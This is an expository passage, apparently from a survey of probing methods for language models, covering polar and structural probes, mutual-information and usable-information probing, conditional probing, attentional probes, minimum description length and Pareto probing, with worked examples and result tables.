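Researchers have since applied the method beyond grammar. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B short descriptions of family trees, metro maps and objects on a grid, and probed for the relations described. Instead of the distance loss, they minimized one minus a smoothed Spearman correlation, the same kind of score they report. This is close to Hall Maudslay and colleagues' recommendation to choose a metric and then build a model that does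 well on it.

They also added a precaution that a parser wouldn't need. Related things tend to appear close together in a description, so a probe could succeed by measuring distance in the text. To prevent this, they listed all the names in a fixed order at the end and took the vectors from that list. In the middle layers, the correlation was about 0.80 for which things were related and 0.50 to 0.70 for how they were related. Both correlations were close to zero on an untrained model.

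### Sentences with invented words

In 2021, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested whether syntactic probes rely on meaning by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an English treebank with invented words that had the same part of speech and regular English endings. They had 1,361 invented words. They kept function words such as "the" and any word for which they had no matching replacement.

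Both probes did worse. The UUAS of the perceptron probe (the 2020 parser) fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The structural probe's lead in DSpr over a baseline of the most common tree shapes shrank by 53 per cent for BERT and 77 per cent for RoBERTa. The baseline scores the same on both sets of sentences, so the lead shrank because the probe's own DSpr fell, by 0.041 for BERT and 0.057 for RoBERTa.

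Hall Maudslay and Cotterell describe the effect as most pronounced for the perceptron probe, but their experiment doesn't establish that borrowing a parser's loss makes a probe depend more on meaning, because a drop in one probe's UUAS can't be compared with a drop in the other's DSpr. To find out which probe relied more on meaning, someone would have to score both probes on both metrics.

Some of the drop may come from how these language models split unfamiliar words into pieces, rather than from the loss of meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first piece's vector. The models probably split invented words more often than real ones, which puts the ending that marks a plural or a past tense in a later piece. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the first piece's vector can't reflect that ending, as it can in BERT and RoBERTa, which process text in both directions. This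 could be one reason why only GPT-2 fell behind even a left-to-right chain.

Zhao and colleagues separated grammar from meaning more strictly by training BERT-style models on artificial text from a probabilistic grammar of English, which picks each word by its grammatical category and not its meaning. Simple probes still recovered reasonable phrase-structure trees. Predicting hidden words can evidently lead a model to encode syntax that a probe can read without help from meaning. The experiment didn't measure how much a probe trained on ordinary English relies on meaning.

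### Errors on larger language models

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, the 2025 study that found the structural probe biased towards nearby words, also covers the polar probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained both probes on ordinary English from the web, using layer 16 of the same three models as in the 2024 polar study. They then tested them on 80,000 generated sentences as well as ordinary ones. The generated sentences had one to three levels of nesting, and with two levels the three constructions look like this:

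- Prepositional phrases: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- Centre embedding: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- Right branching: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

In the first two constructions, nesting separates the main subject from its verb, as the adverbs did in the study's simpler sentences, but it also puts other nouns between them.

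Several errors suggest that the probes follow surface cues. A single prepositional phrase often caused errors in the polar probe. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both "keys" and the adjacent noun "cabinet", and to miss the link between the preposition and its noun. This error was somewhat less common with BERT-large. It was more common when the nearby noun matched the subject in number, and so could have been the verb's subject. It was also more common when the verb had the wrong form for its real subject.

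Results on centre embedding also suggest that the distance between words affects accuracy. In these sentences, the most deeply nested subject and verb are adjacent, and the outermost pair is farthest apart. Accuracy was higher for the deeper pairs, although greater depth generally makes edges harder to recover. On the innermost pair, distances between the raw vectors, with no trained probe, worked as well as either probe.

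Distance only partly explains the loss of accuracy. In right-branching sentences, the subject and verb stay equally close at every level, but accuracy fell with depth before recovering in the last clause. The polar probe also lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe as distance grew. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that having to predict relations as well made the polar probe rely less on surface cues. If so, giving the probe more of the parser's task made it a better diagnostic tool.

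Since a word's predictability hardly mattered, they also expected the probes to handle nonsensical sentences better than long or deep dependencies. The 2021 results are a reason for caution, because invented words lack the familiar meaning and part of speech that even an unexpected real word has.

These probes also don't clearly work better on newer models. The 2024 polar study reports that its code becomes more precise in the latest models, yet BERT-large, the oldest and smallest of the three models it compared at layer 16, had the highest LAS. A likely reason is that Llama and Mistral process text from left to right. In "The old dog chased a duck", they compute the vector for "dog" before they reach "chased", so only the verb's vector can reflect the link between the two. The fairly low UUAS of the 13 newer models in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* may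 also be due as much to the probe's assumptions as to how well the models represent syntax.

### A control instead of a design rule

Zhao and colleagues propose a different criterion for a good probe. They say it should detect only the desired information, scoring low on vectors without context and high on vectors with it. This criterion doesn't specify the loss, the labels or the way the probe builds a tree, so a probe can take any of these from parsing, provided that it scores low when given only the words.

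By this rule, Hewitt and Manning's probe did well on ELMo, where its UUAS rose by 50 points from the context-free layer to the next. The perceptron probe arguably passes too, because on BERT it scored well above a context-free baseline even with invented words. Still, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell thought the baselines in their study did well enough to justify caution, and Zhao and colleagues don't say how low a baseline's score must be.

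The rule is more useful for individual relations than for an average score. DepProbe could probably label most English determiners from context-free vectors, so its success with them is weak evidence about BERT. Similarly, in the 2026 polar study, the probe already identified relation types in family trees fairly well in the early layers, probably because names such as "James" and "Amelia" indicate gender. This makes a high score in the middle layers less impressive.

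The rule also doesn't exclude probes that do all the parsing themselves, which was the original worry about powerful probes. Such a probe would fail on context-free vectors but do well on any vectors that preserved the whole sentence, so it would pass the test. An untrained network is a better check. In Hewitt and Manning's structural probe experiment, the untrained network scored 33 points above the context-free layer.

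## Does a probe expose information or learn the task?

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the vectors encode grammar or only that the probe has learned the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) calls this a false dichotomy. It treats probing as a way to estimate mutual information and concludes that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is.

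### Turning a probe's loss into bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the vector:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\,\log_2 p(t)$$

Here *T* is the label and *p*(*t*) is the share of words with label *t*. Eight equally common tags have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. Uneven frequencies make tags easier to guess, which lowers the entropy. The 16 tags in Pimentel and colleagues' English data have an entropy of 3.61 bits, compared with 4 bits for 16 equally common tags.

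Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that the representation *R* removes:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The conditional entropy *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every label given every vector. Since nobody has such a predictor, researchers can only measure a probe's cross-entropy, *H<sub>q</sub>*(*T* | *R*), which is its average loss on held-out words. The same loss is used to train a linear tagger, but here the logarithms are base 2 so that the result is in bits.

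Suppose that, given its vector, a word is a noun with probability 0.9 and a verb with probability 0.1. The ideal predictor still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. A probe that assigns 0.7 and 0.3 instead has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits. The extra 0.17 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the cost of using the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, so a probe's cross-entropy can't be lower than the conditional entropy, and

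$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

If a set of labels has an entropy of 3 bits and a linear probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits, the vectors hold at least 2.4 bits of information about the labels. If a perceptron reaches 0.4 bits, they hold at least 2.6 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the perceptron's is closer to the true value. By this reasoning, a weaker probe never has an advantage.

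A probe's cross-entropy has to be measured on words held out from its training. A large probe could memorise its training labels and reach a cross-entropy near zero on them, which would make the vectors seem to contain information they don't.

Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between learning the task and finding the information. A probe learns a task by bringing its probabilities closer to the true ones given the vector, which also tightens the estimate of how much information the vector holds about the task. They object to selectivity for the same reason. Choosing probes by how badly they do on a control task favours probes that are poor at memorising, although knowing a language involves memorising many words.

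### Why lossless vectors all hold the same information

Pimentel and colleagues then prove a result that undermines their own advice. The proof, like the argument against powerful probes, assumes that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors.

1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence and nothing else.
2. Processing can't add information about a label, because anyone who has the input can do the processing themselves. This is the data-processing inequality. The vectors therefore hold at most as much information about the grammar as the sentence does.
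3. If every sentence has its own vectors, a table could in principle list which vectors belong to which sentence, and anyone with the table could turn the vectors back into the sentence.
4. Looking something up in a table is also processing, so the sentence holds at most as much information as the vectors do.
5. Each holds at most as much as the other, so the two amounts are equal.

In symbols, *I*(*T*; BERT(*S*)) = *I*(*T*; *S*), where *S* is the sentence. If each word's vector is also unique to its sentence and position, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, the same argument applies to a single vector.

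They defended the assumption on the grounds that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences are infinitely unlikely to share a vector. This isn't convincing, because BERT doesn't draw its vectors at random. The later proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers decoder-only models, where a word's vector holds as much information as the text up to that word, not the whole sentence. Parts of a transformer do merge different inputs, but *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that a transformer can still be invertible for inputs that are actual language, even though it isn't for arbitrary inputs.

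"Already present" is nearly meaningless if it refers to mutual information, because an untrained BERT's vectors contain as much information about grammar as a trained one's, as long as both give different sentences different vectors. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which a representation that assigns every sentence its own integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation does. A rule that probes should "just expose what is already present" in that sense therefore excludes no probe, not even a full parser.

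Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, under their definition, looking for syntax in these vectors is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance. The most accurate probe gives the best estimate of a quantity that is the same for every lossless model. They suggest that researchers define ease of extraction, though they don't attempt to do so themselves.

Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but conclude that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information. An encrypted document and its plain text hold the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. BERT may similarly make a sentence's grammar easier to extract.

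### BERT against vectors without context

Pimentel and colleagues still ran an experiment, using what they call a control function. While a control task replaces the labels, a control function replaces the vectors. It takes BERT's vector for a word, discards the context and returns a fixed vector for that word. In practice, this means giving the probe a fastText vector (a static word vector that takes account of spelling). The gain is the information in BERT's vectors minus the information in the fixed ones:

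$$\text{gain} = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

where *c* is the control function. With ideal predictors, the gain would be how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a word's label once the word is known. This is a fact about the language and not about BERT.

They examined multilingual BERT in 11 languages on two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and naming the grammatical relation between a word and its head. For the second task, the probe received the vectors of both words. For each estimate, they trained 50 perceptrons with randomly chosen settings and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. The table shows some of the results in bits and also gives the gain as a share of the labels' entropy.

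| Task and language | Label entropy | Left by fastText | Left by BERT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) |
| Tags, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) |
| Tags, Finnish | 3.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.06 (−2.0%) |
| Tags, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) |
| Relations, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Relations, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) |

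On part-of-speech tags, BERT beat fastText in only five of the 11 languages: Czech, English, Korean, Marathi and Urdu. On relations, it beat fastText in all 11, with the largest gain in English. Pimentel and colleagues summarise that BERT holds at most 12 per cent more information than the control.

That summary understates BERT's contribution. The 12 per cent is a share of all the uncertainty about English relations, most of which disappears once the two words are known. BERT removes 0.55 of the 1.00 bit that fastText leaves. The tagging results support the other conclusion better. A word's part of speech is usually not very ambiguous, so tagging is a poor test of whether a model represents context.

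The negative gains can't be real differences in information, because discarding context never adds any. They occur when the probe on BERT's vectors falls further short of the ideal predictor than the probe on fastText's vectors does. As a second control, Pimentel and colleagues gave each word an arbitrary identifier, which in theory is as informative as its fastText vector. In English, the identifiers left 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the tag, compared with 0.39 for fastText. This confirms that even the strongest probes they could train were measuring something like ease of extraction.

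### Is the dichotomy valid after all?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction by rearranging the same equation:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}$$

A probe's loss can be low because the vectors hold a lot of information, or because the KL divergence is small. Zhu and Rudzicz take a small divergence to mean that the probe has learned the task.

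The equation is correct, but it doesn't quite capture the original worry, because a small KL divergence means that the probe has used nearly all the relevant information in the vectors, whether by simple reading or by elaborate computation. For lossless vectors, *I*(*T*; *R*) is constant, so if a probe has a lower loss on BERT than on an untrained copy, the whole difference is in the KL term. Comparisons between such models therefore measure how close a given kind of probe comes to extracting all the information, not how much information there is.

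Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. When both use cross-entropy, each method's error is, up to a constant, the difference between two KL divergences, one for the real task and one for the control. To show that the two errors differ only by irrelevant terms, they assume that the control labels are independent of the vectors and that the control vectors contain no information about the real labels.

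The proof is about completely random controls, and neither of its assumptions fits the controls that the two groups used. Hewitt and Liang's perceptrons could predict most of the control labels from ELMo's vectors, and the fastText vectors remove almost 90 per cent of the uncertainty about English tags.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiment gives the claim little support. They trained probes on multilingual BERT, using more than 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked them by both criteria. The rank correlation was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement. They call these correlations high because they are similar to those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. It seems more likely that none of these rankings is very stable.

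Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, tried to estimate mutual information without using a classifier's accuracy. They turned each dependency tree into vectors, one per word, so that words close together in the tree had similar vectors. They trained a small network to score true pairs of BERT and tree vectors above mismatched pairs by maximizing a lower bound on mutual information. They placed the estimates on a scale from random noise to a perfect copy of the tree vectors, and found that BERT encodes more of the syntax than of a graph of the sentence's meaning.

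They consider this more reliable than training a probe. But their estimator is also a trained network, and the tightness of its bound depends on what that network can compute. If BERT's vectors are lossless, the differences the estimator measures are again differences in how easily a network can extract the structure.

### Usable information

If what matters is how much a limited reader can extract, the limit can go into the definition of information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this by naming the set of predictors, 𝒱, that the reader may use. In probing, 𝒱 is the probe family. The remaining uncertainty is now the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

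$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V}\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[r](t)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R)$$

where *f*[*r*](*t*) is the probability that predictor *f* gives to label *t* after seeing vector *r*, and *H*<sub>𝒱</sub>(*T*) is the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach without seeing a vector. The family must include predictors that ignore the vector, so usable information is never negative. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information.

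This changes the meaning of the 2.4 and 2.6 bits in the earlier example. The linear probe's 2.4 bits was the worse estimate of mutual information, but as estimates of usable information the two figures measure different quantities. Linear probes can use 2.4 bits, and perceptrons can use 2.6.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through processing. Suppose a vector has two independent features, each present half the time, and the label is "yes" when exactly one is present. The features determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear probe can't do better than guessing, so the information it can use is zero. If the next layer computes a feature present in exactly the "yes" cases, a linear probe can use the full bit. This is how linear probes on Alain and Bengio's image networks could improve with depth.

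Usable information also provides a reason against the advice to use the largest probe available. Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information from a finite number of examples. The limit is higher for more flexible families of probes and typically falls with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. For a fixed set of labelled sentences, the limit is therefore lower for a simpler family.

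The definition works for any probe family and gives no reason to prefer one. Hewitt and colleagues say that the reason has to come from outside the theory, and that the choice amounts to a hypothesis about how the model encodes the property. The structural probe fits this description well, because its family contains only squared distances after a linear map. A researcher who picks linear probes out of habit is also choosing a hypothesis, but may have no reason to believe it.

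*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses the measure to compare representations. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) motivates information-theoretic methods by repeating the criticism that accuracy mixes what a probe can learn with what the vectors encode.

### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from a model's score, which is how the gain in the 2020 experiment was calculated. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this difference can miss information the baseline lacks. For example, vectors might encode a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open, as with "duck". These vectors would hold exactly what plain word vectors lack, but they would score far lower because most words are not ambiguous. The subtraction would then suggest that they encode nothing new.

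Their solution, conditional probing, gives the probe the baseline as well. One probe receives the baseline vector *B* joined to the model's vector. Another receives *B* joined to a row of zeros, which keeps the input the same size. The difference between their scores estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid B, R)$$

With unlimited predictors, the extra input would make no difference, because a lossless vector already identifies the word. But a linear probe may fail to recover the word from a deep layer, and the subtraction then penalizes the layer for this. In Turkish, where fastText left less uncertainty about tags than BERT did, conditional probing could still have shown whether BERT encoded tag information that fastText didn't.

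Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes to test whether ELMo's first layer gives higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second only because a probe can identify the word more easily there. When they subtracted the word vectors' information about fine-grained tags from each layer's, the first layer had 0.20 bits more than the word vectors and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the first layer added 0.21 bits and the second added 0.20.

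Most of the first layer's lead on these tags therefore did come from word identity. But the first layer stayed slightly ahead, whereas the second had scored higher on Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure. For dependency labels, the lead shrank less, from 0.18 to 0.13 bits.

They also probed the 12 layers of RoBERTa. Plain subtraction shows part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the part already available from the word fades, while the part that depends on context lasts into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

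### A reader with limited data

Usable information limits what a probe may compute but assumes that training finds the best probe in the allowed family. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the data instead. Both were among those who had called the search for syntax nonsensical, and here they look for a definition of information under which it makes sense.

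Their reader is a Bayesian agent, which starts with prior beliefs about how vectors relate to labels and updates them as it sees examples. After *N* examples, *d<sub>N</sub>*, the Bayesian mutual information is

$$I_\theta(R \to T \mid d_N) = H_\theta(T \mid d_N) - H_\theta(T \mid R, d_N)$$

The two terms on the right are the agent's cross-entropy without the vector and with it. Unlike mutual information, which takes the true probabilities as given, this quantity can increase with more examples, because the agent is still learning those probabilities. Processing the vectors can also increase it, if the agent learns faster from the processed form.

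Extra information can even make predictions worse. Suppose an agent has to predict a fair coin and can see a second, unrelated coin. It initially believes that coins tend to match, so it gives the matching side a probability of two-thirds. Its cross-entropy is 1 bit without the second coin and about 1.085 bits with it, so the second coin provides about −0.085 bits of information, whereas the ordinary mutual information between the coins is zero.

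Pimentel and Cotterell trained perceptrons and linear probes on 50 different amounts of data, from a single example to a whole treebank. They plotted the information against the number of examples, so a faster-rising curve means the information is easier to extract. In English tagging, random word vectors started far behind fastText but slowly came close to it, as the theory predicts, because both identify the word. In English, information was easiest to extract from ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. With very few examples of dependency labels, the vectors from BERT and its relatives had negative information, because the probes overfitted and did worse than guessing from the label frequencies.

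These curves describe the situation of someone with a small treebank better than a single score does, but researchers still have to choose a family. With unlimited data, the measure approaches mutual information if the agent's family includes the true probabilities, and usable information for that family if it doesn't. The curve also depends on the agent's prior and how it learns. Pimentel and Cotterell couldn't compute the full posterior over their perceptrons' weights, so they used the single most probable set of weights, which is close to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights.

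### Copying a part of the examined model

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, base the choice of probe family on the model being examined. They argue that a probe meant to measure how much information a component could extract from the vectors it receives should have exactly the same form as that component. For a network's last layer this means a linear probe, in line with Alain and Bengio's argument, but other parts of the network require different probes.

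They applied it to syntax in transformers. Attention heads are the only components that have access to more than one word at a time, so any use of the relations between words has to go through them. A head multiplies one word's vector by a matrix *K* and the other's by a matrix *Q*, and turns the results into weights:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((K r_i)^\top Q r_j\big)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\big((K r_i)^\top Q r_{j'}\big)}$$

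The attentional probe has the same equation and the same matrix sizes as a real head, but *K* and *Q* start from random values and learn from annotated trees. To get the probability of a directed tree *a*, the probe multiplies the weights of its edges and divides by the total for all possible trees:

$$q(a \mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in a} w_{ij}}{\sum_{a'} \prod_{(i,j)\in a'} w_{ij}}$$

A 15-word sentence, the average length in the English data, has about 29 quadrillion possible directed trees. The matrix–tree theorem gives the total without listing them. Training minimises the cross-entropy of the correct tree, so this probe learns from whole trees, as a parser does. The probe copies a part of BERT, but this training makes it much like a parser.

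| Examined model | Best layer | Usable by an attention head | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 bits | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 bits | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 bits | 82% |

The total for English is 31.2 bits per sentence. It is the same for all three models by the data-processing argument, so Pimentel and colleagues estimated it once, with a more powerful neural parser. Their estimate is a lower bound, so the true shares may be smaller. The probe did not extract most of the syntax from an untrained transformer, and this gap is good evidence that training made the trees easier for a head to use.

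They also tried a version with one matrix in place of both *K* and *Q*, which treats the two words alike, as the structural probe does. It extracted at most 23 bits. They conclude that earlier structural probes underestimated what attention could use. But using a single matrix halves the number of parameters, so the 5-bit gap may be partly due to size. Their version also differs from Hewitt and Manning's probe in using dot products and a whole-tree loss instead of distances.

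Pimentel and colleagues divide a probe's measured loss into the uncertainty that no predictor could remove, the loss added by restricting the probe family, the loss added by imperfect training, and the error from a finite test set. The researcher imposes only the restriction on purpose. If the family were as large as BERT itself, the restriction would add almost no loss and the loss from imperfect training would dominate, so the result would reflect the training more than the vectors. An attention head is small enough for training to come reasonably close to the best *K* and *Q*.

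A high score shows what a head could do if someone trained it on grammar. When Pimentel and colleagues put BERT's own attention weights into the formula, no single head produced weights that strongly resembled syntax trees. BERT might spread the work over several heads, or it might not use the trees at all. The 28.0 bits are only an upper limit on what one of its heads extracts. The principle also doesn't determine which component to copy, so a researcher studying part of speech would still have to decide where in the model that information might matter.

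*Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) makes a similar choice with newer models, including the Llama series. It measures usable information at each layer by passing the layer's vector through the model's own output step, which turns the vector into scores for the next word. This avoids training a separate classifier, but the method can miss information that later layers would have converted into a form the output step can read. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines how much of the information that probes find in a model's internal vectors survives the output step and remains in the final scores.

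## Can a probe's complexity be measured instead of capped?

To measure usable information, a researcher has to decide in advance which probes to allow. Another approach is to allow both simple and complex probes and penalize each one for its complexity. Voita and Titov (2020) did this in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* by treating the labels as a message to compress.

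### A sender and a receiver

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the vectors for a set of words, but only the sender has the labels. Description length is the number of bits the sender needs to send the receiver the labels.

If the sender and receiver shared a trained probe, the sender could use it to compress the labels. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so the message's length is the probe's cross-entropy, summed over all the words. But the receiver can't train the probe without the labels, so the sender has to convey the probe as well, and a complicated probe takes more bits. Memorising the labels doesn't shorten the message if describing the probe takes as many bits as listing the labels.

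Voita and Titov tried two ways of conveying the probe. The variational code sends its weights. Sending every weight at full precision would be wasteful, because many weights could change a little without affecting the predictions. The code therefore gives each weight a probability distribution, which is narrow only where the exact value matters. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior distribution α, and the length is

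$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)$$

where θ stands for the weights and β for their distributions after training. The KL divergence is the cost of the probe, and the rest is the cost of the labels. If the prior for a weight is a standard normal distribution, a weight centred on 1 costs about 3.3 bits when its standard deviation is 0.1 and 1.2 bits when it is 0.5. A weight that stays at the prior costs nothing. Training minimises the whole sum. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours switching units off, so training also prunes the probe.

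### The online code on eight words

The online code never sends the weights. Sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed, so the same data will give them identical probes. Then:

1. The sender transmits the labels of a small first block without a probe, at log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels.
2. Both people train a probe on all the labels sent so far.
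3. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block.
4. They repeat the last two steps until the receiver has every label.

Suppose a text consists of the eight words "dog, ran, cat, sat, dog, ran, cat, sat", and each word's vector encodes both which word it is and whether it is a noun or a verb. A control task gives "dog" and "ran" the label "verb" and "cat" and "sat" the label "noun".

A very simple probe could work by counting. If it has seen a clue *n* times, always with the same label, it gives that label a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The clue is the part of the vector that separates nouns from verbs when the probe predicts the real tags, and the identity of the word when it predicts the control.

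| Block | Real tags: probability | Bits | Control: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, ran | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| cat, sat | 2/3 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| dog, ran, cat, sat | 3/4 | 1.66 | 2/3 | 2.34 |
| Total | | 4.83 | | 6.34 |

After training on all eight words, the probe would label further occurrences of them with 100 per cent accuracy on both tasks. The code lengths differ because having seen "dog" helps the probe label "cat" on the real task but not on the control task.

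For the online code, Voita and Titov split the data into 11 blocks, the first holding 0.1 per cent of it. Earlier researchers had shrunk their probes or training sets by hand to make trained models stand out from baselines. Voita and Titov see these adjustments as indirect versions of their two codes. The variational code is shorter when a small probe is enough, and the online code is shorter when a few examples are enough.

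### ELMo's tags again

They repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo with a large perceptron, which had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and had shown low selectivity in 2019. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then for the control.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
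| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Sending the tags without any probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. On layer 1, accuracy on the control, which uses random labels, is only 5.6 points lower than on the real tags, but the variational code is more than five times as long. Accuracy measures how often the probe is right, regardless of how much it had to store. To reach 91.9 per cent on random labels, the probe has to store a list of words with their labels, and each entry makes the code longer.

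The pruned probes show the same difference. The original perceptron had about 2.1 million weights. On layer 1, roughly 40,000 remained after training on the real tags and 307,000 after training on the control.

At layer 0, accuracy is higher on the control task than on the real tags, because the layer's vectors lack context, which the real tags depend on and the control labels don't. Judged by accuracy, this layer encodes random labels better than grammar, but the code for the random labels is 1.6 times as long as the code for the real tags. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes of perceptron on layer 0. Accuracy was misleading in eight of them, and the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

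Some of this gap is inevitable because random labels contain no pattern and so need a long code whatever vectors are used. The gap confirms that code length reflects memorisation, but it provides little evidence about ELMo.

When two layers are compared, layer 1 has the shorter code for real tags. It also has higher accuracy but lower selectivity. The ranking by code length stayed the same over five random seeds, while the ranking by accuracy changed. But layer 1 also has the shorter code for the control labels, so its advantage on real tags may come from encoding word identity, as results from conditional probing suggested a year later. Description length can't distinguish this from a better encoding of grammar.

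Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a copy that kept layer 0 but had random weights above it. For part-of-speech tags from a different dataset, a probe scored 97.8 per cent on the trained first layer and 95.7 per cent on the random one, with online codes of 192 and 294 kilobits respectively. For dependency labels, the accuracies were 94.0 and 90.3 per cent, and the codes were 74 and 106 kilobits.

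They report that their two codes agree, which is mostly true. One exception is coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On layer 2, whether training helped depends on which code is used. The variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56.8 against 54.3 kilobits), but the online code was clearly shorter (55 against 65).

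The online code is still in use. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) applied it to explanations that score each input word by its importance to the answer given by a Pythia or Qwen2.5 model. They trained a classifier on the five highest scores to tell whether a model had answered from a supplied text or from memory, and reported the code length per example. They also estimated mutual information, but noted that this estimate has no penalty for complexity and tends to overfit.

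### Accuracy against complexity

Description length combines fit and complexity in one number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) keep them separate, arguing that choosing probes for accuracy alone, or for simplicity alone, leads to absurd results. Three of the four had earlier recommended the most accurate probe available, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*.

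A probe's complexity can be measured in several ways. For a linear probe with weight table *W*, one measure is the rank, the number of independent directions in the vectors that the probe can use. Another is the nuclear norm, the sum of the strengths (singular values) of those directions. If a probe uses two directions, each with a strength of 3, its rank is 2 and its nuclear norm is 6. Reducing one strength to 0.01 leaves the rank at 2 but lowers the nuclear norm to 3.01.

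For perceptrons, they measured memorisation. They shuffled the labels among all the words in the training set, trained the probe on the result, and took its accuracy on that same set as its complexity. A word can therefore have a different label each time it occurs, whereas a control task gives it the same label every time.

A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose four probes have these scores:

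| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.85 |

B is simpler and more accurate than C, so C is excluded, and A, B and D form the Pareto frontier. The hypervolume is the area under this frontier. The best accuracy is 0.60 with a complexity limit between 0.1 and 0.4, 0.80 between 0.4 and 0.8, and 0.85 between 0.8 and 1. The area is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.67. A representation scores high if simple probes are accurate on it and more complex ones are even more accurate.

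### When the simplest probe wins

Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes per measure for each representation, on treebanks in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging and labelling the relation between two linked words.

When Pimentel and colleagues allowed only probes with a very small nuclear norm, one-hot vectors gave the best accuracy in every language. A one-hot vector is all zeros except for a single one, whose position identifies the word. It contains no information about meaning or context, yet by this standard it encodes more grammar than BERT. The researchers call this result nonsensical and use it to argue against judging representations by simple probes alone.

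They explain it by how much a word's identity reveals about its tag. A dictionary that gives each known word its most common tag in the training data, and unknown words the most common tag overall, tags 86 per cent of English words correctly. Even a very simple probe can use a word's identity if the vector encodes it explicitly.

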